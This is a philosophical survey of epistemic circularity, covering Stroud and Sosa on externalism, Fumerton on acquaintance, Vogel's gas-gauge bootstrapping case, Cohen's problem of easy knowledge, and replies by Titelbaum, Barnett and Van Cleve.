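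Most philosophers today would prefer a theory on which our eyes and brains usually give us true beliefs for natural reasons. Stroud thought that an externalist who holds this theory is in the same position as the imagined Descartes, because she too can say that she has knowledge if her theory is true. She can add that she reached the theory by reliable methods, but then she has good reason to believe it if those methods were in fact reliable, and so on. Mattey reports that Stroud thought the externalist would have to conclude, "I wonder whether I understand human knowledge or not."

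Sosa saw no reason for someone to stop at the conditional claim that perception gives her knowledge if it is reliable. If she also believes that perception is reliable, she can conclude that it gives her knowledge. Sosa argued that someone convinced of both claims can't consistently go on wondering whether she knows.

Fernández Vargas (2018), in *The 'Conditional Position Problem' for epistemic externalism*, argues that the "if" is harder to get rid of. He accepts Sosa's account of justification and grants, for the sake of argument, that a track record can justify us in believing that perception is reliable. He then supposes that someone asks the philosopher to defend this justification. She might reason as follows:

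1. My track-record argument justifies its conclusion only if I am justified in believing its premises.
2. I got the premises by perception, so I am justified in believing them only if perception is reliable.
3. So, if nothing else is wrong with it, the argument justifies me in believing that perception is reliable, provided that perception is reliable.
4. My reason for thinking that perception is reliable is the track-record argument.
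5. That argument justifies me if perception is reliable.

She can repeat the last two steps as often as she likes, but her conclusion will still be conditional. Sosa would tell her to assert outright that perception is reliable. Fernández Vargas objects that she would then be using that claim as a premise while still examining whether she has any justification for it. Similarly, an accountant checking whether last year's accounts are accurate can't settle the question by quoting a figure from them.

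This seems right about the defense, but it doesn't follow that she lacks the knowledge. The accountant may know that the accounts are accurate, because she drew them up carefully herself, and still have to set this knowledge aside while she checks them. Similarly, the philosopher might know that perception is reliable but be unable to use this knowledge when she asks whether she has it. Fernández Vargas thinks that philosophers must be able to defend their justification when someone questions it. Sosa and Stroud disagreed about whether someone who can't give an independent defense can understand her own knowledge.

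### Sosa's two grades of knowledge

Sosa thought we should want more than reliable eyes. In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), he compared beliefs to an archer's shots. A shot may hit the target by luck, as when one gust of wind blows the arrow off course and another blows it back. A better shot hits the target because of the archer's skill. Likewise, a belief can be true by luck or because the believer used a reliable ability such as good eyesight. Sosa called the second kind of belief animal knowledge. A toddler who sees a ball roll under the sofa has it, and so do many animals.

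To have reflective knowledge, a person must also be justified in thinking that her abilities are a reliable source of her belief. Sosa imagined someone who believes that something is white and round and asks herself whether she is justified. If she can only answer "Who knows?", she lacks reflective knowledge, even if her eyes are excellent. An experienced birdwatcher would do better, because she can defend her belief that she sees a goldfinch using her knowledge that the light is good and that she seldom mistakes other birds for goldfinches.

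Sosa took the structure of this theory from Descartes's distinction between an atheist's clear awareness of a truth and "true knowledge". Descartes relied on rational insight and deduction, with some help from memory, to reach the higher grade. Sosa also let us use perception, introspection and ordinary reasoning from experience. A person can therefore have animal knowledge before she knows anything about the reliability of her eyes, and then use her eyes and other faculties to find out how reliable her eyes are. Sosa thus rejects the requirement that we know a source to be reliable before it can give us knowledge, which produced Sextus's problem of the criterion. Critics have complained that his theory makes knowledge of our own reliability too easy to get. Sosa later said that we can't establish that a faculty is working properly by using that faculty alone, so the higher grade has to draw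 on several faculties at once.

In 1994, Sosa defended this use of our faculties by considering a complete theory of human knowledge. A theorist would have to arrive at it by some means, such as perception, memory or reasoning. Since the theory covers all our means of knowing, she would have relied on sources whose reliability it is supposed to explain. No theorist could avoid this, however clever she was and whatever faculties she had. Sosa concluded that it is not a defect in our theory that we can't avoid it either.

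Stroud agreed that the circularity is unavoidable, but wrote, "We differ in what moral we draw from that thought." He thought the circularity gave us good reason to be dissatisfied. People can reasonably be disappointed about something impossible. A woman may want to know exactly how her life would have gone if she had taken another job, and she may still be curious after learning why nobody can tell her. But she would be wrong to conclude that she doesn't understand the life she has had. Sosa's argument doesn't remove the disappointment, but it makes the disappointment harder to treat as evidence that something is wrong with our knowledge.

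They also disagreed about what a philosopher needs besides a true theory. Sosa accepted that she needs a good reason to believe it, but asked, "Why must one also see oneself as having such a reason?" Ranalli (2015), in *Meta-epistemological Scepticism*, answers with the example of a philosopher who has a hidden talent for spotting true theories. This talent leads him to believe a true theory of how justification is possible, so his belief has a reliable source. But a demon prevents him from thinking about any reasons for the theory, and his mind goes blank whenever a colleague asks him to defend it. It seems that he doesn't understand how justification is possible, and that he would come closer to understanding it if the demon left him alone.

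The example shows that understanding takes more than a reliably formed true belief, but not that we need reasons independent of our faculties. A scientist who studies vision can say a great deal about light, eyes and the conditions in which people make mistakes, so she can answer when someone questions her. She lacks only a defense that never relies on observation. Someone with reflective knowledge in Sosa's sense is much more like her than like the philosopher with the demon.

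### The crystal-ball gazer

Sosa saw that his view might seem to justify almost anything. Suppose some people form beliefs about distant events by looking into crystal balls. One of them consults her ball about whether gazing is reliable and sees images of gazers getting things right. She now believes that gazing is reliable, and this belief fits well with her others, but she reached it by gazing. We likewise rely on perception when we conclude that perception is reliable. If circular support is good enough for us, it is hard to see why it isn't good enough for her.

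Sosa replied that the gazer and the perceiver may reason equally well and have equally consistent beliefs, but that perception is reliable and gazing is not, so only the perceiver's theory is true. She can also know that it is true, because she learned it from a source that gives knowledge.

This is a fair answer to the charge that the theory puts the two on the same level. A bad witness can say "I am telling the truth" in the same words as a good one, and this doesn't make the good witness's statement false. Bergmann, in *Externalist Responses to Skepticism*, calls the wider complaint "Anything Goes", because believers in voodoo could also defend themselves by saying that their beliefs meet an externalist's conditions. Saying so would not make it true.

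In 2004, Stroud granted that perceivers might know things and crystal-ball gazers might not, but asked whether perceivers were any better placed than gazers to understand how they know. He took Sosa to hold that in perception we are aware only of features of our own experiences, and never perceive that there is a table in front of us. If so, we believe that our experiences are reliably connected with tables much as the gazer believes that the images in her ball are reliably connected with events elsewhere. She can conclude that she knows by the same reasoning as we do, and she checks the connection by consulting more images, as we do by consulting more experiences.

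Ranalli supports Stroud with another example, in which someone has spent their life in a room with a television and has learned everything from its screen. Whenever the screen shows a tree, there is a tree outside. The person might keep a record of the trees they have seen on the screen, but it is hard to see how they could learn from it that the pictures match anything outside the room.

The comparison with crystal balls gets some of its force from what we know about actual gazers, who also have eyes. If the ball shows a sunny afternoon and it rains, a gazer can see that the ball was wrong. The parallel holds only if the gazer has no other access to the world, and then she would be more like the person in the room with the television than like a fortune-teller. We would have no obvious reason to think her foolish. Her position seems hopeless because she never encounters the world itself.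 Whether our own position is like hers depends on whether perception gives us only experiences.

### Seeing that other people see

Pritchard and Ranalli's *On Metaepistemological Scepticism* draws attention to what Stroud called the "straightforward" answer to the question of how we know about the world, which is that we can see that there is a table in the room and thereby know that there is one. Stroud thought this answer was true, and even that we can know it is true by looking, since we can often see that someone else sees the table. He found no suspicious circularity in this because we simply see that other people see the table, rather than inferring it.

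Pritchard and Ranalli use this to correct a common reading of Stroud as an internalist. Internalists set a condition on being justified, whereas Stroud set one on understanding human knowledge. He thought that if many people knew about tables but nobody knew that anyone had such knowledge, nobody could answer the philosopher's question, even though those people would still know about the tables.

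So Stroud's objection does not support the first step of the skeptic's argument, that a source justifies beliefs only if we have independent reason to think it reliable. An externalist who rejects that step has an answer to the skeptic even if Stroud is right that externalists have no general explanation of human knowledge.

It is less clear why the straightforward answer doesn't provide the explanation. According to Pritchard and Ranalli, Stroud thought that the philosophical problem arises only if we suppose that, strictly speaking, we never perceive that there are tables. If we do perceive this, there is nothing especially deep about how we know it. He argued that externalists who accept that we are aware only of our experiences are no better placed than the crystal-ball gazer to understand their knowledge, while those who deny this can give the straightforward answer and don't need an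 externalist theory to solve the problem.

Externalists might reasonably take the second option and keep their theory. Pritchard and Ranalli point out that the two may be compatible, since seeing that there is a table could itself result from a reliable ability. The theory could still explain why someone who sees a table knows that it is there and someone who makes a lucky guess does not. But it would not solve a problem that arises only if nobody ever sees a table.

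### Fumerton and philosophical assurance

Fumerton complained that externalists make it too easy to answer the skeptic. In *Metaepistemology and Skepticism* (1995), he insisted that we can't use perception to justify the reliability of perception, or memory to justify the reliability of memory, and called such attempts "blatant, indeed pathetic circularity". Externalists have to allow these arguments, and he took this to count against externalism.

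He thought that philosophers want assurance, which a philosopher has about a belief when she has no further reason to ask why she should accept it. He compared them to a child who asks why the sky is blue. When she is told about wavelengths of light, she asks why those wavelengths look blue, and she isn't satisfied when an adult finally says "That's just how it is." He argued that reliabilists can't provide assurance because their answers always invite another question. If a woman has stubbed her toe, they will say that she is justified in believing that she is in pain as long as the belief came from a reliable process, but she can then ask whether it did.

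Fumerton thought that the questions end with direct acquaintance, a relation in which the fact that makes a belief true is before the person's mind. The woman with the stubbed toe is directly aware of her pain. To be justified in the way that matters to philosophers, she must be acquainted with the pain and with the correspondence between the pain and her belief about it, and Fumerton thought nobody could want more than that.

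He didn't think we are acquainted with physical things. Someone hallucinating a hand can have the same justification for believing in it as someone who sees one, so the hand itself can't be part of the justification. So we can't get assurance about our hands the way we get it about pain. On this account, memory seems to have the same problem, since no one is acquainted today with last week's toothache.

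Bergmann doubts that acquaintance gives us assurance even about pain. Philosophers who believe in acquaintance, including Fumerton, admit that someone can think a fact is directly before her mind when it isn't. A demon could make this happen with all our beliefs about our own experiences. Fumerton can't explain how he knows that he isn't the demon's victim by saying that the facts seem to be before his mind, because they would also seem to be if he were. He can say that he has assurance if he is really acquainted with his pain, but critics of externalism object to this kind of conditional answer.

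Fumerton would answer that he can also be acquainted with the fact that he is acquainted with his pain. But someone could be mistaken about this too. Pritchard and Ranalli report Bergmann's further objection that anyone who relies on acquaintance to show that acquaintance justifies beliefs is doing what Fumerton criticized externalists for doing. Fumerton would reply that his case differs because acquaintance provides assurance, but whether it does is the point in dispute.

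Fernández Vargas, by contrast, thinks his problem affects only externalists. An internalist who doesn't make reliability a condition of justification can use a track-record argument without depending on its conclusion. This is true, but such an internalist must have some other condition for justification. Bergmann's demon could make that condition seem to be met when it isn't, unless the condition is so undemanding that merely thinking all is well with our beliefs satisfies it.

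Fumerton and Stroud agreed that externalism is unsatisfying but disagreed about what would help. Fumerton thought that acquaintance with tables would be enough, but that we don't have it. Stroud thought that we perceive that there are tables, and can know that we do, but that this doesn't give us the general explanation we want. Pritchard and Ranalli think Fumerton has the stronger position. If we have the table itself in view and know that we do, it is hard to say what is still missing. Stroud could only answer that when we explain our knowledge in this way, we rely on some of the knowledge we set out to explain.

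### What would show how knowledge is possible?

Whether this matters depends on what kind of explanation we need. In *The Possibility of Knowledge* (2007), Quassim Cassam takes the philosopher's question to be how something is possible despite an apparent obstacle. For example, someone might ask how a steel ship can float when steel is denser than water. We can answer that the hull is full of air, so the ship as a whole is less dense than water. We don't have to list all the ways ships can float, or prove that ships exist to someone who has never seen one. Cassam thinks that to explain how knowledge is possible, we should identify the means of getting it, such as seeing, and deal with whatever seems to stop those means from working.

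Cassam later applied this approach to Stroud's demand in a 2009 paper that Ranalli discusses. He distinguished two kinds of explanation. A "full-blooded" explanation would show how knowledge of the world arises from something that isn't yet knowledge of the world. A "modest" one might say that a woman knows there is a cup on the table because she can see that there is. This already credits her with knowledge, since nobody can see that there is a cup without knowing that there is one. But it is still informative, because she might have known it in another way, such as by being told. He thought we have no good reason to insist on full-blooded explanations.

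Ranalli objects that whatever makes it look impossible to know about cups also makes it look impossible to see that there is a cup. This seems right for someone who worries that all her experiences might be a dream. She won't feel better when we say that she knows about the cup by seeing that it is there. But on Cassam's approach, we then need an answer to the argument about dreams. It isn't obvious that this answer must also explain all our knowledge of the world without taking any of it for granted.

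Cassam suggested another way to meet Stroud's demand. A toddler can see a smoke alarm without knowing that it is a smoke alarm, or even having the idea of one. If seeing an object doesn't amount to knowing anything about it, we could explain knowledge as developing from such seeing. Ranalli argues that no explanation of this kind can satisfy Stroud's demand and also avoid skepticism. One difficulty is that a philosopher who says that toddlers see smoke alarms relies on her own knowledge that there are toddlers and smoke alarms.

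Biologists routinely use sight to explain sight. They look at retinas through microscopes and read the results of experiments, and nobody thinks that this makes their explanation worse. Using sight this way can even reveal its faults. Anyone can find the blind spot in one eye by closing the other, staring at one of two marks on a card, and moving the card nearer until the second mark disappears. Stroud contrasted the study of knowledge with the study of digestion, but the study of sight is a closer comparison, because a biologist who studies sight relies on what she sees, while a scientist who studies digestion doesn't use her own digestion as evidence.

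The biologist is explaining how we see, not answering a reason to think that nobody can. If we had such a reason, we could not answer it by describing what she saw through her microscope. Without one, her account of light, lenses and nerve cells seems to leave out only further details. So an explanation that relies on perception may be perfectly good until someone presents an obstacle that affects all perception at once.

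Stroud thinks the obstacle is the idea that we perceive only our own experiences, never how things are in the world. His own view of seeing gives us a reason to reject that idea. In his 1994 reply to Sosa, he said that if we can't separate all our knowledge of the world from what we get in perception, we have no completely general question to answer. He suggested looking again at where the demand for a general explanation comes from, in the hope that we might resist it. He didn't expect this to make us happy, because we would learn only that we can't have what we wanted.

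### A disagreement about success

Pérez Chico (2026), in *Metascepticism and the Traditional Epistemological Project*, reports J. Adam Carter's 2020 argument that Sosa and Stroud did not convince each other because they were talking past each other. Stroud assumed Sosa thought that we first know about our experiences and then get from them to knowledge of the world. But on Sosa's view, when a woman looks at a cup and, because of her good eyesight, correctly believes that it is there, she knows that it is there. She may have experiences while this happens, but she doesn't have to know about them first.

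This helps Sosa against the comparison with the crystal-ball gazer, who has to start from what she sees in the ball. Pérez Chico agrees that Stroud may have misread Sosa but doubts that this settles the matter, because a theory might have nothing to do with inner experiences and still fail to make our knowledge intelligible to someone who wonders whether she has any. He thinks the two men had different standards for a successful theory of knowledge. Sosa required that our beliefs be true because of reliable abilities, while Stroud required that a person be able to understand, from her own point of view, how she knows.

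Pérez Chico then asks whether Stroud or Sosa gave up on the traditional project altogether, a position he calls "metascepticism". His two main conditions are that a metasceptic thinks it unnecessary to resolve a person's doubts from her own point of view, and judges theories by a different standard. The case is stronger if the philosopher also argues that the traditional standard is impossible to meet. Pérez Chico concludes that Sosa is a metasceptic, and that Stroud comes close to being one because he kept a standard that he thought nobody could meet.

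The verdict on Sosa seems too harsh. He introduced reflective knowledge partly because he thought a person who can't say whether her belief is justified lacks something important, so he cared how things look from her point of view. He gave up only the demand that she answer without using her faculties. The verdict on Stroud is also doubtful, because he met neither of the two main conditions. He never stopped wanting to resolve the person's doubts, and he didn't replace the standard.

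If the quarrel is about standards, we can still ask how much it matters that a theory fails to meet one. Nobody could explain all human knowledge without relying on some of it, whether our faculties are excellent or hopeless, so this failure gives us no reason to think they are unreliable. But for the same reason, it is little comfort that our faculties support each other when we use them to examine themselves, unless they could have failed that test.

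## The gas gauge and easy knowledge, 2000 to 2025

In 2000, Jonathan Vogel described a test of reliability that no instrument could fail. He used it as an objection to reliabilism, because reliabilists seem to have to accept its result. Two years later, Stewart Cohen argued that the same problem faces anyone who thinks a source can give us knowledge before we know that it is reliable, an idea that many answers to the skeptic depend on.

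### Roxanne's test

Vogel's character Roxanne drives a car with a reliable gas gauge. *Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity* retells the story as Vogel gave it in 2008, when he added that she has never investigated this gauge or any other and has no information about them. When the gauge reads "F", she immediately believes that the tank is full. Then she reasons as follows:

1. The gauge reads "F", as she can see.
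2. The tank is full. She believes this because of the gauge.
3. So the gauge is right this time.
4. She does the same on many other days, and each time she concludes that the gauge is right.
5. So the gauge is reliable.

Philosophers call this bootstrapping, after the impossible feat of lifting yourself by your own bootstraps. Roxanne compared the gauge only with beliefs she had taken from it, and few people think this gave her a good reason to trust it. She could have tested it by pushing a dipstick into the tank, or by filling the tank to the top and then looking at the gauge.

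Reliabilists have trouble saying where she went wrong. Her eyesight is reliable, so she is justified in believing that the gauge reads "F". The gauge is reliable too, so she is justified in believing that the tank is full. Step 3 follows logically from these beliefs. By the end she has a large sample in which the gauge was always right, and reliabilists accept generalizing from such samples. So she seems justified in believing that the gauge is reliable. Vogel thought this absurd and concluded that reliabilism was false.

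Evidence against the gauge would be a defeater, meaning that it would take away her justification, but she has no such evidence. In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum argues that treating her lack of evidence for the gauge as a defeater would go against the spirit of reliabilism. Doing so would also undermine Goldman's answer to the skeptic.

Blaming the generalization in step 5 doesn't help much. Titelbaum imagines that Roxanne somehow knows in advance that her gauge is either always right or always wrong. She then needs only one reading. She sees "F", believes that the tank is full, and deduces that the gauge is right today and therefore always right.

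The driver's reasoning in Vogel's example has the same form as Alston's track-record argument for perception. Alston accepted that such an argument could justify its conclusion. But Vogel's example makes this harder to believe, because we know how to test a gas gauge properly.

### Cohen's two problems

According to Cohen's KR principle, a source can give you knowledge only if you know that it is reliable. Anyone who rejects this principle allows what he calls basic knowledge, which is knowledge from a source you don't yet know to be reliable. Cohen argued that basic knowledge leads to easy knowledge, meaning that people could learn far too easily that their sources are reliable.

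Altschul (2012), in *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, points out that this problem affects not only reliabilists but also philosophers who think that an experience can justify a belief by itself. On their view, someone who wants to know whether her color vision is reliable could look at a card that seems red, believe that it is red, and note that it is as it looks. After enough cards, she could conclude that her color vision is reliable, but this test is no better than Roxanne's.

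Cohen's other example needs only one look. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* describes him shopping for a red table with his son, who worries that a table that looks red may be white with red lights shining on it. Cohen could answer:

1. The table looks red.
2. So the table is red.
3. If it is red, it is not white with red lights shining on it.
4. So it is not white with red lights shining on it.

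The son would not be satisfied, and most parents would not be either. They would check for the lights. But if Cohen knows by sight that the table is red, it is hard to deny that he can know what obviously follows.

Closure is the principle that if we know some things, and know that something else follows from them, we know that too. In *Easy knowledge, closure failure or skepticism*, Melchior argues that anyone who accepts basic knowledge must either accept easy knowledge or reject closure. In his example, a person reads 73 degrees on a thermometer and concludes that the landlord hasn't rigged it to show 73 falsely. If she can know the temperature but can't know that the landlord hasn't tricked her in this way, closure fails.

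Peter Klein objected in 2004 that such conclusions are weaker than they sound. "The table is not white with red lights shining on it" is true as long as the table is red, whatever the lighting. So knowing that it is true doesn't show whether the table's appearance was a good guide to its color. Melchior replies that we can easily strengthen the conclusion. The son can see that the table looks red. If he also knows that it is red, he can conclude that its appearance is accurate. He has then learned something about his source without checking anything.

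### What ten matches are worth

Roxanne's matches seem worthless because she would have got them whether or not the gauge worked. To put numbers on this, suppose her gauge is either perfect or stuck on F, and she thinks the two equally likely. The tank is full on a quarter of days, and its levels on different days are independent. For ten days, she writes down the gauge's reading and the tank's level. A friend then looks through her notebook and tells her only how many pairs match.

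If she copied each level from the gauge, all ten pairs match. They were certain to match whether the gauge was perfect or stuck, so the result leaves the odds even.

Now suppose that she measured the level with a dipstick. If the gauge is perfect, ten matches are again certain. If it is stuck, a pair matches only when the tank is full, and the chance of this happening ten times in a row is

(1/4)^10 = 1/1,048,576,

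or about one in a million. Ten matches with the dipstick therefore change the odds from even to about a million to one that the gauge is perfect.

The example includes the friend because the readings themselves are evidence about whether the gauge works. A gauge that reads "half" is not stuck on F. If Roxanne saw "F" ten days in a row, she would have excellent evidence that the gauge was stuck, because a perfect gauge would do this only about once in a million times. Yet by her own method, she would count the ten readings as ten successes.

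A reliabilist can question this calculation's assumption that, when Roxanne copied from the gauge, she learned only that her notebook entries matched. If the gauge is perfect, then on a reliabilist's view she also knew how much gas was in the tank each day. A reliabilist may therefore say that the actual levels were part of her evidence. In that case she had the same evidence as with the dipstick, that the gauge agreed with the tank on ten days, and the odds should again be about a million to one.

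If the gauge is stuck, she never learned the levels, and her only evidence is the matching entries. On this view, her evidence depends on whether the gauge works, and she can't tell which evidence she has. Internalists think her evidence must be the same in both cases because everything seems the same to her, so on their view the odds stay even.

So the dispute is about what Roxanne's evidence is, and arithmetic can't settle that. Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, argues that Bayesian methods, which treat reasoning as updating probabilities in light of evidence, can solve some of the most pressing problems for reliabilism. But a Bayesian calculation starts from a description of the evidence, and the two sides would describe Roxanne's evidence differently.

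The reliabilist's answer also makes the stick seem oddly unnecessary. If Roxanne were about to drive across a desert, a sensible passenger would want her to check the tank with the stick, even if the gauge was in fact perfect and she had recorded ten matches in her notebook.

### A test that cannot fail

One diagnosis is that Roxanne's belief is insensitive, meaning that she would still hold it if it were false. If her gauge were stuck, she would still conclude that it was reliable, whereas if she had checked it with the dipstick, she would soon have noticed that something was wrong. Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that insensitive beliefs are not knowledge, so on his view Roxanne doesn't know that her gauge is reliable.

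This condition also rules out knowledge that people seem to have. Suppose a woman sees her keys on the table and infers that she is not mistaken in believing they are there. If she were mistaken, she would still think that she wasn't. So on Nozick's proposal she might know where her keys are without knowing that she is right. Melchior notes that Vogel and Sosa both found this result unacceptable. Nozick could accept it because he rejected closure.

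Titelbaum offers a more precise account of what is wrong with a test that can't go badly. He calls an investigation of some claim "no-lose" if it meets three conditions:

- Before the investigation, the person has no justification for the claim.
- She knows that the investigation won't leave her with justification for thinking that the claim is false.
- She knows that if the claim is true, the investigation will leave her with justification for believing it.

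In his example, a king hears from a source he knows to be unreliable that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell true stories about his conquests if the rumor is true, and to make up convincing ones if it is false. The jester obeys because the king would otherwise have him killed. The rumor is true, and so are the stories. A theory that lets the king believe each story would allow him to conclude that the rumor is true, even though he had arranged to hear nothing against it.

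Roxanne's test is a no-lose investigation if she understands reliabilism and plans the test in advance. She knows that she will end up believing the gauge is reliable, and that this belief will be justified if it is true. She also knows that if the gauge is unreliable, her record will never show it. Titelbaum thinks that no correct theory of justification allows such investigations, except in a few special cases, such as those involving memory loss.

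Vogel had considered a similar suggestion and rejected it, because a person can know that she is conscious even though checking can give her only one answer. Titelbaum replies that anyone who can ask whether she is conscious already has justification for believing that she is, so her check doesn't meet the first condition for a no-lose investigation. Drilling for oil is not a no-lose investigation either, even if there is oil below, because the driller doesn't know in advance that he won't find the ground dry.

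A theory can avoid no-lose investigations by rejecting closure or by giving us justification for trusting some sources from the start. Titelbaum shows that it can also avoid them by holding that people can always tell when they lack justification. Suppose Roxanne could always tell. If she finished her test without justification for trusting the gauge, she would notice, and she could reason that the gauge must be unreliable, since a reliable one would have justified her. But she knew that the test would never give her a reason to think the gauge was unreliable. So she must finish with justification whatever happens. She can work this out before she starts, which means she already had the justification and didn't get it from the test.

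Externalists generally deny that we can always tell when we lack justification. Titelbaum concludes that anyone who wants to avoid both skepticism and no-lose investigations has to give up externalism or closure.

This seems to explain Roxanne's mistake better than insensitivity does, but it doesn't cover every circular argument. *Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity* points out that a crystal ball could answer that it is unreliable, so consulting it about itself is not a no-lose investigation. Alston's record of perceptual beliefs might not be one either, since closer looks could have constantly contradicted first ones. Someone who compares sight with touch also risks finding that the two disagree.

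### Reusing what one has inferred

In 2010, Jonathan Weisberg traced the problem to how Roxanne combines her beliefs. He proposed a "no feedback" principle, which is roughly that we can't use uncertain conclusions drawn from our premises to support a further conclusion that the premises wouldn't support on their own. Roxanne infers the tank's levels from the readings, then uses those levels to argue that the gauge is reliable. The readings alone don't make its reliability likely, so under this principle she isn't entitled to her conclusion.

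Douven and Kelp argue in *Proper bootstrapping* that we should not reject this kind of reasoning altogether, and that fairly modest restrictions are enough. They draw on an older discussion in the philosophy of science about how scientists sometimes use a theory to calculate a quantity from one set of measurements, then use that quantity to test the same theory against another set. The test relies on the theory, but the second set of measurements could still contradict it. Roxanne, by contrast, checks her gauge only against itself, so she could never find a mismatch.

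Weisberg's principle also has trouble with Vogel's 2008 version of the story. In it, Roxanne forms her belief that the tank is full directly, much as people form beliefs about what they see, without inferring it from the fact that the gauge reads "F". A principle about inferences would have to cover such beliefs too, or she could avoid it by not thinking about the reading until afterwards.

Michael Cohen (2025) argues in *Perfect‐Recall and Bootstrapping Reasoning* that bootstrappers mishandle the passing of time, because they misapply a principle of perfect recall that their reasoning tacitly involves. The principle is roughly that people keep what they know as they learn more. Roxanne needs something like it because on the tenth day she adds up what she learned on the previous nine.

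Perfect recall is easy to misuse when what someone knows is about her own knowledge. A woman may know at breakfast that she doesn't know last night's football score, but she can't still know this after she has read the score in the paper. Cohen presents this misuse as one defect in bootstrapping and thinks it can explain away some aspects of the reasoning. This diagnosis seems to fit Roxanne's ten days of records better than the red table case, where a single look appears to be enough.

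### Trusting the gauge in the first place

Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, thinks Roxanne made her mistake on the first day, when she believed the tank was full because of a gauge she had no justification to think was reliable. In his view, we should not rely on an unverified source of this kind for beliefs about anything, including its own reliability.

Barnett argues that her belief about the tank on the first day was not justified, because it is hard to block her reasoning at a later step. If she is justified in believing that the tank is full, she seems justified in believing that the gauge was right that day, and then that it was right on all ten days. If a gauge had five possible readings and picked among them at random, it would be right ten times in a row only about once in ten million times. So if she is justified in believing that the gauge made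 no mistakes, she can hardly stay undecided about whether it is reliable.

This doesn't mean she should ignore the gauge. Barnett holds that, in simple cases, our confidence in what a source tells us should match how reliable we expect the source to be. If a source is equally likely to be always right or to guess at random, we should be 75% confident in its answer to a yes-or-no question.

In the case where the gauge is either perfect or stuck on "F", Roxanne should be 50% confident that it is perfect and 25% confident that the tank is full before she looks. If she sees "F", her confidence that the tank is full should rise to 40%, but her confidence that the gauge is perfect should fall to 20%, because a stuck gauge always reads "F" and a perfect one does so only a quarter of the time. If she simply believes that the tank is full, she treats the gauge as much more trustworthy than her evidence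 allows.

Barnett finds that asking a source whether it is reliable can be a better test than Roxanne's. He imagines an island where knights always answer correctly and fools answer at random. If a stranger is equally likely to be a knight or a fool and says he is a knight, the chance that he is one rises to two in three, since a fool might have said no. Reid thought it ridiculous to ask a man whether he is honest, but he is right only if we expect a dishonest man to say yes as readily as an honest one.

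Descartes faced a worse possibility, a deceiver who makes his mind go wrong systematically. Suppose the stranger may also be a knave, who always answers incorrectly and so will also claim to be a knight. If knights, knaves and fools are equally likely, the stranger's claim to be a knight makes it less likely that he is a fool, but he is still as likely to be a knave as a knight. We have no more reason than before to expect his next answer to be right. Barnett therefore rejects Keith DeRose's suggestion that Descartes could learn something of value by finding that careful reasoning supports itself.

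Barnett thinks Roxanne needs prior justification for trusting her gauge. If we needed the same for trusting our eyes, the skeptic would have the first step of the argument. To avoid this, Barnett suggests that the requirement applies to external sources, such as gauges and other people, but not to a person's own faculties. If we may trust our faculties without prior justification, he sees no further problem in using them to check themselves.

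He then has to accept a test of color vision in which a person looks at a series of cards and counts each of their color judgments as a success. This test seems just as worthless as Roxanne's, although it relies on one of the person's own faculties. So either we are wrong to think the card test worthless, or bootstrapping has some other fault besides trusting an unverified source.

### Learning about color without looking

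In 2010, Stewart Cohen proposed how we could be justified in trusting our color vision before we use it. Van Cleve (2015), in *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?*, explains that Cohen's proposal depends on reasoning from suppositions. For example, we can suppose that most pit bulls are dangerous and infer that the one next door probably is. We can then conclude that if most pit bulls are dangerous, the one next door probably is too, without knowing whether most of them are.

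Cohen accepted the rule that if something looks red to you, you may believe that it is red unless you have a reason not to. Van Cleve spells out how someone could use it with her eyes closed:

1. Suppose that a certain card looks red to me.
2. Then, by the rule, it is red.
3. So if the card looks red to me, it is red.
4. I could have reasoned the same way about any card, so any card that looks red to me is red.

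With similar reasoning about other colors, she would have some justification, before looking at any cards, for thinking that her color vision is reliable. She might lose it later, for example if an optician found that she was color-blind. Cohen could then say that bootstrapping is harmless but pointless, because it adds nothing to the justification she already had.

Van Cleve objects that this reasoning, which may seem even easier than Roxanne's, misunderstands how experience justifies beliefs. Being in the state of having a card look red to us justifies us in believing that it is red, and someone who only supposes that it looks red is not in that state. She could reason from the supposition if she already knew that things that look red are red, but that is what she is trying to establish.

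He compares her to Descartes's atheist, who is certain of a proof while he attends to it but can doubt it later. If Cohen's method worked, the atheist could suppose that he clearly and distinctly perceives something, infer that it is true, and conclude that everything he clearly and distinctly perceives is true. Then he could trust yesterday's proof of a theorem without needing God. Van Cleve thinks Descartes would be right to object.

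The objection is weaker against a philosopher who already accepts Cohen's rule. She seems able to work out in advance what she would be entitled to believe if a card looked red to her. But Van Cleve notes that this might prove only that her color vision gives her justified beliefs, when she wanted to know whether it gives her true ones. A person with poor color vision could have many justified but false beliefs before she found out that her vision was poor.

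Van Cleve also finds a conflict in Cohen's position. If a card's looking red is enough to justify believing that it is red, nothing more is necessary. But Cohen says that a person without justification for trusting her color vision would not be justified in believing that the card is red. Cohen answers that the appearance is enough and that the justification for trusting color vision is always available anyway. That answer depends on the reasoning from suppositions, which Van Cleve thinks doesn't work.

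### Easy or impossible

Van Cleve had argued in 2003 that we must choose between easy knowledge and skepticism. If the KR principle is false, a source can give you knowledge even if you don't know that it is reliable. You can then collect knowledge from the source and use it to conclude that the source is reliable, as Roxanne did. If the principle is true, you must know that a source is reliable before it can give you any knowledge. This is the first condition in the problem of the criterion, and it makes knowledge impossible, because you would need a second source to show that the first is reliable, a third to show that the second is, and so on without end.

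Cohen's version of the principle, which lacks the word "first", falls between these cases. Sosa still thought that anyone who accepted it would face a vicious circle. Wright (2011), in *Frictional coherentism?*, calls the choice between this circle and easy knowledge "the Dilemma".

In 2002, Cohen tried to find a middle position by borrowing Sosa's distinction between animal and reflective knowledge and applying the KR principle only to reflective knowledge. On his view, once a child has enough animal knowledge that fits together, she gains reflective knowledge of her surroundings and of her own reliability at the same time, so neither has to come first.

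To keep animal knowledge from becoming easy, Cohen denied that closure applies to it. This seems hard to accept, because it implies that a child can have animal knowledge that the tank is full but lack animal knowledge of what obviously follows. It is also unclear how well beliefs must fit together for reflective knowledge, since Roxanne's beliefs about her gauge fit together perfectly.

*Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity* suggests that a reliable method justifies a belief only if the person has often enough tested that method against her other methods and found that they agreed. This requirement may separate the two cases. She doesn't have to remember the tests or have done them on purpose. A toddler tests her sight against her touch whenever she reaches for a toy she can see. Roxanne has never compared her gauge with anything else, so she is not justified in believing that the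 tank is full.

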